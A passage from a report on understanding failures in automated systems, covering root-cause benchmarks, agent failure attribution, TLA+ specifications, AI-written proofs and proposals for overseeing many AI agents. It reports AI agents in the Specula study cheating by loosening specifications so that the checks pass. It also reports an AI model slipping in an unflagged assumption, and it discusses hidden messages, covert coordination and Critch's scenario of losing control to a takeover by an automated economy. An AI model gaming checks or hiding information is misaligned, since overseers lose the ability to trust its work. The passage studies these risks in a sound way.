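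His idea of coupling is useful even if accidents are avoidable. Railway loosened its system's coupling by adding the 48-hour delay, which protects a customer who has no idea why an agent deleted a volume. So time can partly make up for a lack of understanding. Cloudflare has less room for delay because it sends out the file every few minutes to keep up with new kinds of bots, but it could still try each file on a few machines before sending it to the rest.

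### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports make it easy to overestimate how obvious a fault was, because their writers already know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them a particular outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Readers of the five steps of the DynamoDB failure also know the outcome, and they see only the events that mattered, while the engineers had to find those events among thousands of others.

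The writers also have their own interests. Amazon sells Kiro, and Railway sells hosting to people who use agents. Crane wrote while his customers were in trouble, after contacting lawyers and before Railway recovered the data. The Financial Times' anonymous sources may have had grievances after Amazon's job cuts. Companies choose which mistakes to describe. Cloudflare published its engineers' wrong guesses, so its report is more useful than AWS's for studying how people understand a failure, although AWS's describes the software more precisely.

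Incident reports can't show how often agents' changes cause failures, because they leave out the changes that went well. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Suppose agents take part in 20% of a company's outages. If they make 10% of all changes, each of their changes is 2.25 times as likely to end in an outage as a person's. If they make 60% of the changes, each is one-sixth as likely. This comparison would still be unfair if people kept the riskiest changes for themselves.

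Failures that people prevented are also missing from incident reports. An engineer needs to understand the system well to spot an odd plan and stop an enactor in time, but customers never hear when this happens. Woods points to the steady stream of incidents that could cause an outage but that engineers handle well. A company could record these in as much detail as its disasters, including what each person believed at the time, and compare the cases where people understood the problem in time with those where they didn't.

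## Tests of tools that explain failures and decisions

During the outages at Amazon and Cloudflare, engineers had to find a few decisive events among thousands. Different tools can do part of this work by recording what a system did, searching the records for a cause, or answering a planner's questions about a decision. Researchers usually test whether a tool's answer is right, but rarely whether reading it helps a person understand the system better.

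### From a slow page to an overloaded replica

A trace consists of spans, one for each call from one service to another. Each span records the request's ID, the operation, how long it took, whether it succeeded, and which span called it. Software uses the record of which span called which to arrange the spans in order.

Suppose an online shop's order page usually loads in 220 milliseconds (ms), but one customer waits 4,200. The trace of that request shows four services and a database read:

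| Call | Called by | Total time | Time on its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order page | Customer's browser | 4,200 ms | 50 ms |
| Order history | Order page | 4,150 ms | 60 ms |
| Delivery dates | Order history | 4,090 ms | 40 ms |
| Stock | Delivery dates | 4,050 ms | 50 ms |
| Read from replica 2 | Stock | 4,000 ms | 4,000 ms |

A list of slow services would include all four. The last column excludes the time each one spent waiting for the next, and shows that almost all of the delay came from replica 2. In traces of other requests, the same read takes 20 ms on replicas 1 and 3. An engineer can send all reads to those two and see whether the page recovers.

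Without the trace, the engineer might look for whatever changed when the page slowed down. Customers reload slow pages, so visits rise at the same time, and the engineer could conclude from the graphs that the shop has too many visitors. Adding web servers wouldn't help, because replica 2 would still be overloaded. The trace prevents this mistake, but it wouldn't reveal an unrelated program, such as a monthly report, that was using up the processor on the same machine.

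Experienced engineers also confuse coincidence with cause. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, describe an incident at a large cloud company in which web pages slowed and active database sessions fell from 391 to 52. The engineer on call blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that repairing the database had not helped. The cause was another program, whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting it solved the problem. The engineer wrote down how the fault had spread, with a warning that session counts are unreliable, and six days later used these notes to find a similar fault quickly.

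### The origin of a stock figure

A trace records the steps of a request but usually not the data behind the answer. Data provenance records which rows and processing steps produced each result.

Suppose a dashboard reports 140 bottles of shampoo when the warehouses hold 100. The provenance record shows that the total came from one row of 60 bottles in the north and two rows of 40 in the south. It also shows that a program loaded the southern warehouse's file at 6:00 and again at 6:05. An engineer can delete the duplicate row, then follow the record forwards to find every forecast and order that used it. A trace of the dashboard's query wouldn't reveal the error, because it would show only that the request was fast and successful.

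Provenance would also help with the two agents that each ordered 60 bottles. If the record includes the stock reading behind each order, both orders trace back to the same reading of 40, and nobody has to reconstruct the timing from two logs. But provenance lists only the rows that contributed to an answer, so if a delivery never reached the database, the provenance of the stock figure looks normal.

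*DataTrace* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find a defective piece of data by following such a record. It grades the evidence and reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer, because an agent can guess correctly. With only five data objects on the path, a random guess is right one time in five. A study that *DataTrace* cites found a similar problem with coding agents. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests had reached the correct repair through a chaotic or unverified process.

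### Scores for automated diagnosis

Working back from a failure to the component and event that started it is called root cause analysis. To test a program that does this, researchers give it the records of a failure whose cause they already know. Three benchmarks, or standard sets of cases, differ in what they count as correct:

- **OpenRCA.** Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from a telecom, a banking and a market system, with over 68 gigabytes of measurements, logs and traces. A question may ask for the faulty component, the reason, the starting time or a combination. As Gopal and Krishnan (2026) explain in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, full marks require every requested item to be right, with the time correct to within 60 seconds.
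- **RCAEval.** Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RCAEval*, collected 735 failures from two demonstration shops and a demonstration train-ticket site. Researchers caused the faults deliberately, and a method has to rank the faulty service as high as possible.
- **ITBench-AA.** Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses 59 incidents on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. A model that misses any root cause scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are root causes. Suppose a network rule is blocking a web page. Naming the rule scores 1, naming the rule and the page scores 0.5, and naming only the page scores 0.

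Scores have risen quickly:

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 11.3% (January 2025) | 58.0% (August 2026) |
| RCAEval | 24% (October 2025) | 74.1% (August 2026) |
| ITBench-AA | 47% (May 2026) | 56.2% (November 2026) |

Each ITBench-AA score was the best of any model at the time. The May score is from Claude Opus 4.7, and the one in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* is from GPT-5.6 Sol. The two August scores come from Huang, Lyu and colleagues, who connected GPT-5.5 to Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and added a program that keeps notes on past diagnoses. The program learned from the first 80% of the cases, including their correct answers, and they tested it on the rest, so the August scores apply to a system that already has records of solved failures. Without the notes program, Codex scored 44.9% on OpenRCA and 57.4% on RCAEval.

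Knowledge of the particular system seems to matter a great deal. When Gopal and Krishnan extracted rules about faults from one copy of the market system and used them on another, the share of cases solved rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. They also report that an earlier program scored between 34% and 47% on the three parts of OpenRCA with its store of knowledge, and between 10% and 16% without it. The engineer with the misleading database sessions also had to learn about that system.

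The earlier RCAEval score is less impressive than it looks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a published statistical method with a crude rule that blames whichever service sets off the most alerts. Averaged over six parts of RCAEval, the method ranked the right service first in 24% of cases and the rule in 58%. In most cases in the older benchmarks, the faulty service also had the most obvious symptoms. Fang and colleagues then built a harder set of 1,430 failures, on which 11 existing methods averaged 21% and the best reached 37%.

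Newer language models do much better than the crude rule. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on the same 90 cases from eight public datasets. The crude rule ranked the right component first in 33% of them. Three simple setups that gave a language model the evidence and let it reason or investigate freely averaged 65% to 77% across three mid-priced models. Five agents that researchers built for diagnosis averaged 16% to 53%. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol had the best result, 88.9%, at about 26 cents and under five minutes per case.

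One case shows why the specialised agents did worse. A configuration fault disconnected a shop's inventory service, so it received no requests and logged no errors. The shopping-cart service, which depended on it, produced almost 20 times as many errors as before. One specialised agent followed a fixed procedure that did not include reading the logs, and it identified the cart as the cause. Two statistical methods searched for increases, so they ranked the collapse in inventory requests 372nd of 373 measurements. Codex compared all the data from before and during the fault, then found log lines recording the cart's failed connections to inventory.

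Bi and colleagues didn't test whether removing the fixed steps would improve those agents. Gopal and Krishnan removed a five-step procedure from theirs, and the number of solved cases rose from 11 to 22, although the difference could be due to chance.

An average score also hides large differences. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) point out in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that a method's lead in a combined ranking doesn't show which systems it leads on. The notes program of Huang, Lyu and colleagues solved 73% of the telecom cases but 37% of the market cases. Scores also vary by chance. When Bi and colleagues ran Codex three times with a weaker model and the same setup, it scored 62%, 69% and 76%. An operator has no answer key during an outage, so they can't tell whether a given run is one of the better ones.

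Some benchmark cases may be impossible to solve. Bi and colleagues rejected 56 of the 542 cases they screened because they could find no evidence of the fault in the records.

For systems like those in supply chains and databases, the most serious limit of the benchmarks is that they test whether a tool can find a faulty component. In 87 of the 90 cases, exactly one component is faulty. Amazon's DynamoDB outage would not fit this format, because every program followed its procedure and the fault was in their timing. A tool could score 89% on these cases and still explain such interactions poorly.

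### Which agent went wrong

When several AI agents work together, their messages form a long transcript, and someone has to find where the work went wrong. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied over 1,600 records of such work from seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) lists the three groups they fall into. In a shop run by agents, they might look like this:

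- **System design.** The instructions permit only approved suppliers, but the purchasing agent orders from another one.
- **Misalignment between agents.** The warehouse agent knows that a delivery is lost but doesn't tell the ordering agent.
- **Task verification.** The checking agent approves an order for 12,000 bottles without comparing it with the forecast of 1,200.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all of these failures, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly organised group. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that diagnose faults. Disobeying the task's instructions accounted for 11.8% of failures and wrongly approving a result for 9.1%. Verification failures were a strong sign that the whole task had failed. A company could use such figures to decide where to add checks, but a label like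 "information withholding" doesn't explain why the agent withheld the information.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets a more specific task, in which a program reads the transcript of a failed run and must name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Suppose a forecasting agent writes 12,000 instead of 1,200 in step 3, the ordering agent uses the figure in step 6, and the checking agent approves the order in step 9. The correct answer is the forecasting agent at step 3. A program that answered with the forecasting agent at step 1 would name the right agent but direct the engineer to the wrong step.

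The best method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Identifying the agent is much easier because there are few candidates. In one part of the test, a typical run has between three and four agents, so a random guess would be right more than a quarter of the time. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that a method using the older model GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of one set of cases and the right step in 6.9%.

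Programs built for this task have since found the step more accurately than language models. *StepFinder* (2026) reports more than three times the accuracy of one language-model method on the harder part of the 2025 test. *ASCon* (2026) reaches 81.6% for the agent and 63.9% for the step, but on a different set of transcripts, so these figures can't be compared directly with 53.5% and 14.2%. On the 2025 test, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still found the step much harder to identify than the agent.

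These methods also assume that one agent made one decisive mistake, but neither agent did in the case of the 160 bottles of shampoo. A program that had to choose one would probably select the second agent as the cause, and a manager might then adjust an agent that works. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows each failure to have more than one label, because failures can have several interacting causes. This is more realistic, but the labels would still need to describe how the causes combined.

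### What if a supplier closes?

Many companies plan with an optimisation model, which consists of a cost to minimise and constraints, such as each supplier's capacity. A program called a solver finds the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraints. Planners often want to know why a plan looks as it does and what would change it, but few can edit the model themselves.

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) introduced OptiGuide, Microsoft's tool for asking questions about supply chain plans in ordinary language. The language model turns the question into a small change to the optimisation model, the solver runs again to work out the plan, and the language model puts the result into words.

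Suppose a company needs 100 cases of shampoo in its northern warehouse and 80 in its southern one, and can buy from three suppliers:

| Supplier | Cost per case, north | Cost per case, south | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | $4 | 120 |
| B | $5 | $3 | 100 |
| C | $6 | $7 | 100 |

The cheapest plan buys 100 cases from A for the north and 80 from B for the south, at a cost of $440. The planner asks, "What if supplier A closes?" The language model adds one constraint:

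cases from A to north + cases from A to south = 0

The solver's plan is now to buy 80 cases from B for the south, 20 from B for the north and 80 from C for the north. The total cost is 240 + 100 + 480 = $820, so the closure would add $380. B is the next cheapest supplier for the north, but it can't take the whole northern order because it would then have to supply 180 cases and can supply only 100. A person reading the table might overlook this limit and expect a total of $740.

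The answer is correct only if the added constraint matches what the planner meant. If A closes next month, or its last delivery is already on the road, the constraint is wrong, but the language model's summary may sound just as convincing. A planner who knows a little algebra can check this one-line constraint much more easily than the whole model.

The answer also holds only for the company's model of the supply chain, which may leave out what other firms would do. A's other customers would need shampoo too, and some would go to B. If that left only 60 cases of B's capacity for this company, B and C together could supply 160 cases, and the plan would fall 20 cases short. The solver can calculate this shortfall only if someone thinks to ask about it.

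*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) gives further examples of questions planners may ask, such as what a 15% rise in demand would cost or whether the remaining factories could meet all demand if one shut down. Microsoft has used OptiGuide to plan where to place servers for its cloud business. According to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the tool was over 90% accurate in this work, and planners and engineers liked it. This suggests that its answers are usually correct, but not that planners who used it made better plans or could predict the next plan without it.

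### Correct explanations and useful ones

An explanation is correct if it matches what happened in the system, and useful if it helps a reader predict or repair the system better. A complete trace with hundreds of calls may be correct but help nobody. OpenRCA, RCAEval and ITBench-AA measure only correctness, because they compare the program's answer with an answer key and don't test whether it helps engineers.

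Very few papers on explainable AI include a study with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned anything like a user test in the title or abstract, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run a study with people. The search would have missed papers that described their user tests only in the main text, but even ten times as many studies would be only 7% of the total.

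Even fewer must have measured usefulness in this sense, because the 128 include human studies of any kind. Many only asked participants whether an explanation was clear, or which of two they preferred when one was obviously bad. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. People tend to overrate their own understanding, so participants' ratings are poor evidence that an explanation worked.

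An explanation can do harm when the tool is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* found that people who could see a model's formula were worse at correcting its large mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted a model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of help and found that, when the model was wrong, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgement were significantly less accurate than those with no help. People who saw only the judgement did slightly worse than people with no help, but that difference could be due to chance. None of these experiments took place during an outage. In an outage, engineers can test a suggestion by trying a repair, but they have less time to think, and a wrong repair can make the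 outage worse.

Studies of working engineers mostly collect opinions. In *DrP* (2025), which describes an investigation tool at Meta, more than 80% of developers reported faster repairs. They may well be right, since the tool carries out steps they used to do by hand, but a survey can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. In *ARGUS* (2026), the tool's developers caused faults in a test system, graded ten of its explanations for correctness, and then asked six on-call engineers how useful the explanations seemed. The engineers did not have to repair anything, so the interviews measured only perceived usefulness.

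*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a more realistic study design. Eight on-call engineers worked for eight weeks with an AI agent that handled incidents alongside them and suggested changes to their repair instructions. The study compared this period with eight weeks without the agent. The incidents were real but differed between the two periods, and one team is a small sample.

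Some of the better evidence on repair times comes from ordinary written troubleshooting guides. Huang, Lyu and colleagues cite figures from Microsoft, where serious incidents took an average of about 13 hours to bring under control when the right guide was attached, compared with about 18 hours otherwise. The incidents with guides may have been easier, because people write guides for problems they have seen before. The figures also measure only speed, and an engineer who follows a guide successfully may be no better at predicting the next failure.

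## Formal specification and proof

Traces and diagnosis tools help engineers work backwards from a failure. With a formal specification, which is a mathematical description of what a system may do, a computer can search for failures before they happen. A specification of this kind has three parts:

- a state, which is a list of values that describes the system at one moment
- a set of allowed steps, each with a condition for when it can happen and a rule for how it changes the state
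- one or more invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state the system can reach.

For the two agents that order shampoo, the state would include the stock, the goods on order and the figure each agent has read. A sensible invariant is that stock plus goods on order never exceeds 100, which the total of 160 violates.

### Two processes and three plans

The race condition behind Amazon's October 2025 outage is simple enough to model by hand. A web name points to one numbered plan, the active plan. At the start, plan 1 is active, and plans 1, 2 and 3 are in storage. Process A has picked up plan 2, and process B has picked up plan 3. Each process takes three steps, where *n* is the number of its plan:

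| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Check | If *n* is higher than the active plan's number, the process continues. Otherwise it stops. |
| Apply | Plan *n* becomes the active plan. |
| Clean up | The process deletes every plan with a number below *n*. |

The invariant is that the active plan is in storage. It holds if one process finishes before the other starts, but the steps can also happen in this order:

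| Step | Active plan | Plans in storage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A checks: 2 is higher than 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B checks: 3 is higher than 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B applies plan 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A applies plan 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B cleans up | 2 | 3 |

The name now points to a plan that no longer exists. A's check was right when A made it, but B's next step made it out of date. The six steps can run in 20 different orders, and the invariant breaks in the 6 where B applies its plan after A's check but before A applies its own. In Amazon's system, the clean-up deleted only much older plans, so a short delay did no harm and the fault could stay hidden for years.

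Engineers often write such models in TLA+, a specification language developed by Leslie Lamport. A program called a model checker starts from the initial state, follows every allowed step and tests the invariant in each state it reaches. If the invariant fails, the checker prints a counterexample, which is the list of steps that led to the failure, as in the table above.

### Which check to change

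Making the clean-up skip the active plan fixes four of the six bad sequences. In the other two, B deletes plan 2 before A applies it, so A still points the name at a missing plan. If A repeats its check just before it applies the plan, B can still act between the second check and the change.

The repair that works is to make the check and the change a single step that no other process can interrupt. A then compares 2 with 3 when it tries to apply its plan, and stops.

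A model checker can confirm this for two processes and three plans, and a short proof extends it to any number of either. With the combined step, the active plan's number never falls. A process deletes only plans older than one it has applied, so it never deletes the active plan or a newer one. Any plan that passes the check is newer than the active one, so it is still in storage.

Someone who has followed this argument can predict how the system would respond to changes. Adding a fourth process or lengthening the delay would do no harm, but restarting the numbering at 1 would block every update.

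### Amazon's experience

Amazon's engineers have used formal specifications since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) covers ten large systems. One was DynamoDB, whose designer had already simulated lost and reordered messages, run long stress tests and written informal proofs. A model checker still found a fault that could lose customers' data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the fault, which took a sequence of at least 35 steps to produce.

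In another case, a fault had surfaced only after months of testing, and engineers had already designed and reviewed a repair. One of them spent two weeks learning TLA+ and describing the algorithm in it. The model checker found the fault in seconds. It then found that the proposed repair failed in a different sequence of steps, much as sparing the active plan does in the small model. A stronger repair passed the check.

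These cases are good evidence that specifications help engineers choose repairs that work. Newcombe and colleagues also argue that a specification helps engineers share one accurate mental model, because design documents are ambiguous and the code is too long to absorb quickly. If so, specifications would reduce the problem STELLA describes, in which each engineer has a different picture of the system. But the argument is based on the engineers' own impressions. Newcombe and colleagues didn't test whether reading a specification helped people predict the system's behavior.

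Specifications have also proved harder to learn than the early reports suggested. In 2015, Amazon's engineers were getting useful results after two or three weeks, but the first users were probably unusually keen. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ as its use spread. Many teams now use P, a language that describes a system as machines that send each other messages. This is closer to how the engineers already think about software.

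Neither language solves metastable failures such as retry storms, because every component can be following its specification during one. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict such failures from a specification. Brooker and Desai report that Amazon increasingly studies them with simulations, some of which reuse existing specifications.

### A correct design and faulty code

When DynamoDB had an outage in October 2025, Amazon had specifications for many parts of it, but none for the programs that caused the outage. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said this at a company conference later that year, according to an automatic transcript that Kazuya published as *AWS re:Invent 2025*. After the outage, the team built a TLA+ model from old design documents and code comments, with help from Amazon's AI assistant, Q. The model showed that the original design was correct. The code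 had gradually come to differ from it in small details. Howard concluded that a model written at the beginning would not necessarily have helped.

The team then asked Q to compare the model with the code that had been running that day. Engineers had to judge which of the differences it found were only simplifications in the model, such as a fixed list of plans where the real planner keeps producing new ones, and which had led to the race condition. They corrected the code, repeated the comparison and had a validated fix two days after the outage.

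A specification is a much better guide to a running system if somebody keeps checking that the two match. In 2015, Newcombe and colleagues answered "we do not know" whenَasked how they knew the code matched the design. Amazon has since built a tool, PObserve, that compares a system's logs with its specification, both in tests and in live use. The comparison could also help people notice problems, since a log entry that the specification doesn't allow is a warning even if customers have seen nothing wrong.

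A model can also leave out a detail that matters. Howard explained that the enactors could not repair the damage themselves because each update also had to record the previously active plan, so that operators could return to it, and the code failed when that plan no longer existed. The small model above has no such record, so a process that picked up a plan 4 would apply it and the name would work again. The model therefore explains how the addresses disappeared, but wrongly predicts that they would soon come back.

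### Specifications written by AI

Writing a specification of real code used to take experts months. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it for eleven systems. It checked whether each specification was valid TLA+, ran, matched recordings of the real system, and satisfied the right invariants.

Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks for its formal specification of a spinlock, a simple mechanism that makes one program wait for another. It did far worse on Etcd, a database whose replicas use a procedure called Raft to agree on the order of changes. Its specification matched 8% of the actions in Etcd's code, or 15% when a program first translated the code statement by statement. The other three models' specifications of Etcd didn't run well enough to compare. Across the benchmark, the models' specifications violated 8% of safety properties, which rule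 out bad events, and 42% of liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually.

Some of the failures were hard to spot. In an article for SIGOPS, a group for operating systems researchers, members of the same team describe a polished specification of Etcd that Claude wrote. It passed the syntax check and ran in the model checker, but it closely resembled the specification in the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd. An engineer who relied on it would have mistaken the textbook protocol for the way Etcd works.

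Those models are now old, and newer ones do much better when they have to test their work against the code. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications of 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB. It found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, and reproduced them in the running code. Developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the team reported. A run takes 1.5 to 10 hours.

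The AI agents tended to cheat when a specification didn't match a recording of the real system. For example, an agent could make the recording fit by letting a machine vote for any candidate in an election, although the code forbids this. Cheng, Su and colleagues therefore require the specification to pass two tests. It must allow everything the real system did, and it must satisfy the invariants. A rule that allows too much will probably fail the second test.

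For most of the bugs, the checker returned the shortest sequence of steps that causes the fault. Half of these sequences had nine steps or fewer, and 90% had 18 or fewer. Sequences of nine steps are short enough for people to read, and *Specula* also turns them into tests that reproduce the fault. This gives engineers a much better explanation than a log from an outage, because they can change one step and see whether the fault goes away. The agents found about a fifth of the bugs before any model checking, while reading the code and writing the specification.

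### Proofs for 123 libraries

A model checker usually covers a limited number of processes or steps, while a proof can cover every case. Proofs of real software used to be very rare. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of code, took experts years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that many other programs reuse. Claude turned existing tests, which try random inputs, into statements about all inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs, each of which finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. OpenNET's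 *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Claude found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

Nobody needs to read the proofs, which run to about 180 million lines, because a small, trusted program checks every step. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people still have to review the property, the definitions and the model of the machine. He would always name the property that was proved rather than call software "formally verified".

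The property proved in this project is narrow for distributed systems, because each proof covers a single program handling one input. Amazon's enactors could have had such a proof and still deleted the active plan, because neither crashed. Proofs about interactions between programs start from specifications like the small model, and *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on writing these proofs. The paper suggests that specifications and proofs could become a lasting record of a system's design, now that AI has made them much easier to produce.

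### The wrong property

A valid proof can be useless if people misunderstand what it proves. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI model had to formalise the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model added the assumption that *x* is a whole number without flagging it. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and any conclusion follows, which made the false statement provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but anyone can check the example.

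Such mistakes are common even in reference material. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, examined a benchmark for writing formally verified code and found that the reference specifications were arguably wrong in 80 of its 161 tasks.

Bugs can also lie outside what a proof covers. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of 105 million test runs of a program with a computer-checked proof. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did find two bugs outside the scope of the proof, including one in the software the program needs in order to run.

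### Demand and learned behaviour

Supply chains are harder to specify than databases because nobody has an exact description of what customers will buy or how an AI agent will respond. *SysMoBench* includes no systems with neural networks. Keles expects specification to get harder as software gets closer to its users, because the meaning of "correct" becomes less clear.

Engineers can still prove useful limits without describing or understanding an agent's reasoning. They can write a specification in which agents may try to order any quantity at any time. If the database rejects any order that would take stock plus goods on order above 100, the total stays within 100 whatever the agents do. This proof would rule out the 160 bottles, but as with the plans, the database has to check the total and record the order in one step.

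But the same invariant holds even if the agents never order anything. To prove that the shelf won't be empty, engineers have to fix the ordering rule and make an assumption about demand. Suppose that every 7 days a program orders enough to bring the stock, including bottles already on order, up to 100. Deliveries always take 5 days, and customers never buy more than 8 bottles a day. The 100 bottles have to last 12 days, until the next order arrives, and customers buy at most 96 in that time, so the shop never runs out. If customers buy 9 a day, the shop needs 108 bottles and can run out. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about demand is now false, and only planners who know about the limit of 8 will expect a shortage.

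## Proposals for research and human oversight

Somebody has to notice when a proof's assumption about demand stops being true, and a large company would have to monitor thousands of such assumptions across automated systems that affect each other. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) ask how one person or institution could comprehend many AI systems at once. They are mainly worried about human extinction and AI far more powerful than ordering software, but their proposals also suit a retailer with a few hundred agents.

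### Understanding many AI systems at once

Economists describe a single decision-maker by what it wants and what it believes. Critch and Krueger would like an equally rigorous model of a group with one goal. The model would also have to include the messages members send and their norms, which are rules that restrict each member for the good of the group. Suppose ten ordering agents share a supplier that is running short, and the norm is that none may order more than it sold last month. If each sold 100 cases and they all follow the norm, an engineer can prove that they will order at most 1,000 in total, however they reason.

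Critch and Krueger suggest starting from Dec-POMDPs, models of shared decision-making that are very hard to solve in the worst case. They worry that a good theory could also help AI systems coordinate in ways people can't stop, and they found the methods of 2020 poorly suited to groups that include a person. The later models of metastable failures and agent bullwhip are rigorous, but each covers one kind of failure in a simplified system.

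They also want people to be able to read the messages that machines send each other. They expect this to help in the same way that laws requiring companies to keep legible records make corruption harder, though not impossible. For example, a shop's agent could order 300 cases from a supplier's agent and state that 200 are for expected sales and 100 are a precaution against a shortage. A planner who read this would know not to treat all 300 as demand.

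Critch and Krueger warn that training that rewards messages for satisfying readers may produce messages that satisfy people without informing them, and that a system can hide information inside a message that looks ordinary. Agents built on language models now write in plain English, but the typhoon experiment showed that a readable reason may not reveal how large an agent's response is or how much it costs. Commercial standards also let companies keep their agents' reasoning private. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes A2A, a protocol through which one agent asks another to do a job. Agents publish what they can do, but they don't have to reveal their plans, tools or instructions.

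Another proposal is to classify the relationships between agents and detect them automatically. The labels "cooperating" and "competing" are too crude even for relationships between people. Critch and Krueger imagine a woman who insists on checking a colleague's newsletter before it goes out. She may doubt his judgement or loyalty, or may only want others to know that she approved it. In a supply chain, two retailers' agents may never exchange a message and still compete for the same supplier's stock. An engineer could detect this competition in a simulation by raising one agent's orders and seeing whether the other's deliveries fall.

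Researchers usually build a group of agents and then look for interesting behaviour, a practice Critch and Krueger expect to become less safe as AI improves. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a stronger agent in the middle of the supply chain cut its own costs but raised the chain's total, which shows why it matters to test the whole group. Shared weaknesses are harder to spot because, as Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns, when similar agents make the same mistake, a person monitoring them sees confident agreement. Three independent programs that each miss 10% of faulty orders will all miss the same one only once in 1,000 faulty orders, but if they always fail together, they will all miss one in 10.

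The last of these proposals is layered reporting. A chief executive can't follow the work of thousands of employees, but can read summaries from a few managers and ask for details. Critch and Krueger suggest that AI systems could act as middle managers, with people at several levels of the hierarchy. If everyone reads ten reports, three levels cover 1,000 agents and four cover 10,000.

It is hard to decide what these reports should leave out. If each warehouse reports only its total stock, readers will not notice 60 surplus bottles of shampoo among thousands of others, but a count of orders based on outdated readings would reveal the fault in one line. Critch and Krueger doubt that anyone knows how to ensure that such reports are accurate and not just plausible. They also warn that an institution might employ too few people to read them, either to work faster or to avoid accountability. Nobody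 appears to have tested whether layered reports help people oversee a supply chain.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which people lose track of an automated economy. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't automate fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with each other, until this "production web" needs nothing from anyone outside it. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies still serve people. Eventually the companies use up farmland, water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

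Critch tells the story in several versions. Automation starts with managers in one and with engineers in another. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries give in. The ending is the same each time because competition drives every version. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues if one participant is disrupted and doesn't depend on who performs which step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. Similarly, correcting one company's software might achieve nothing unless the competitive pressure on all the companies falls.

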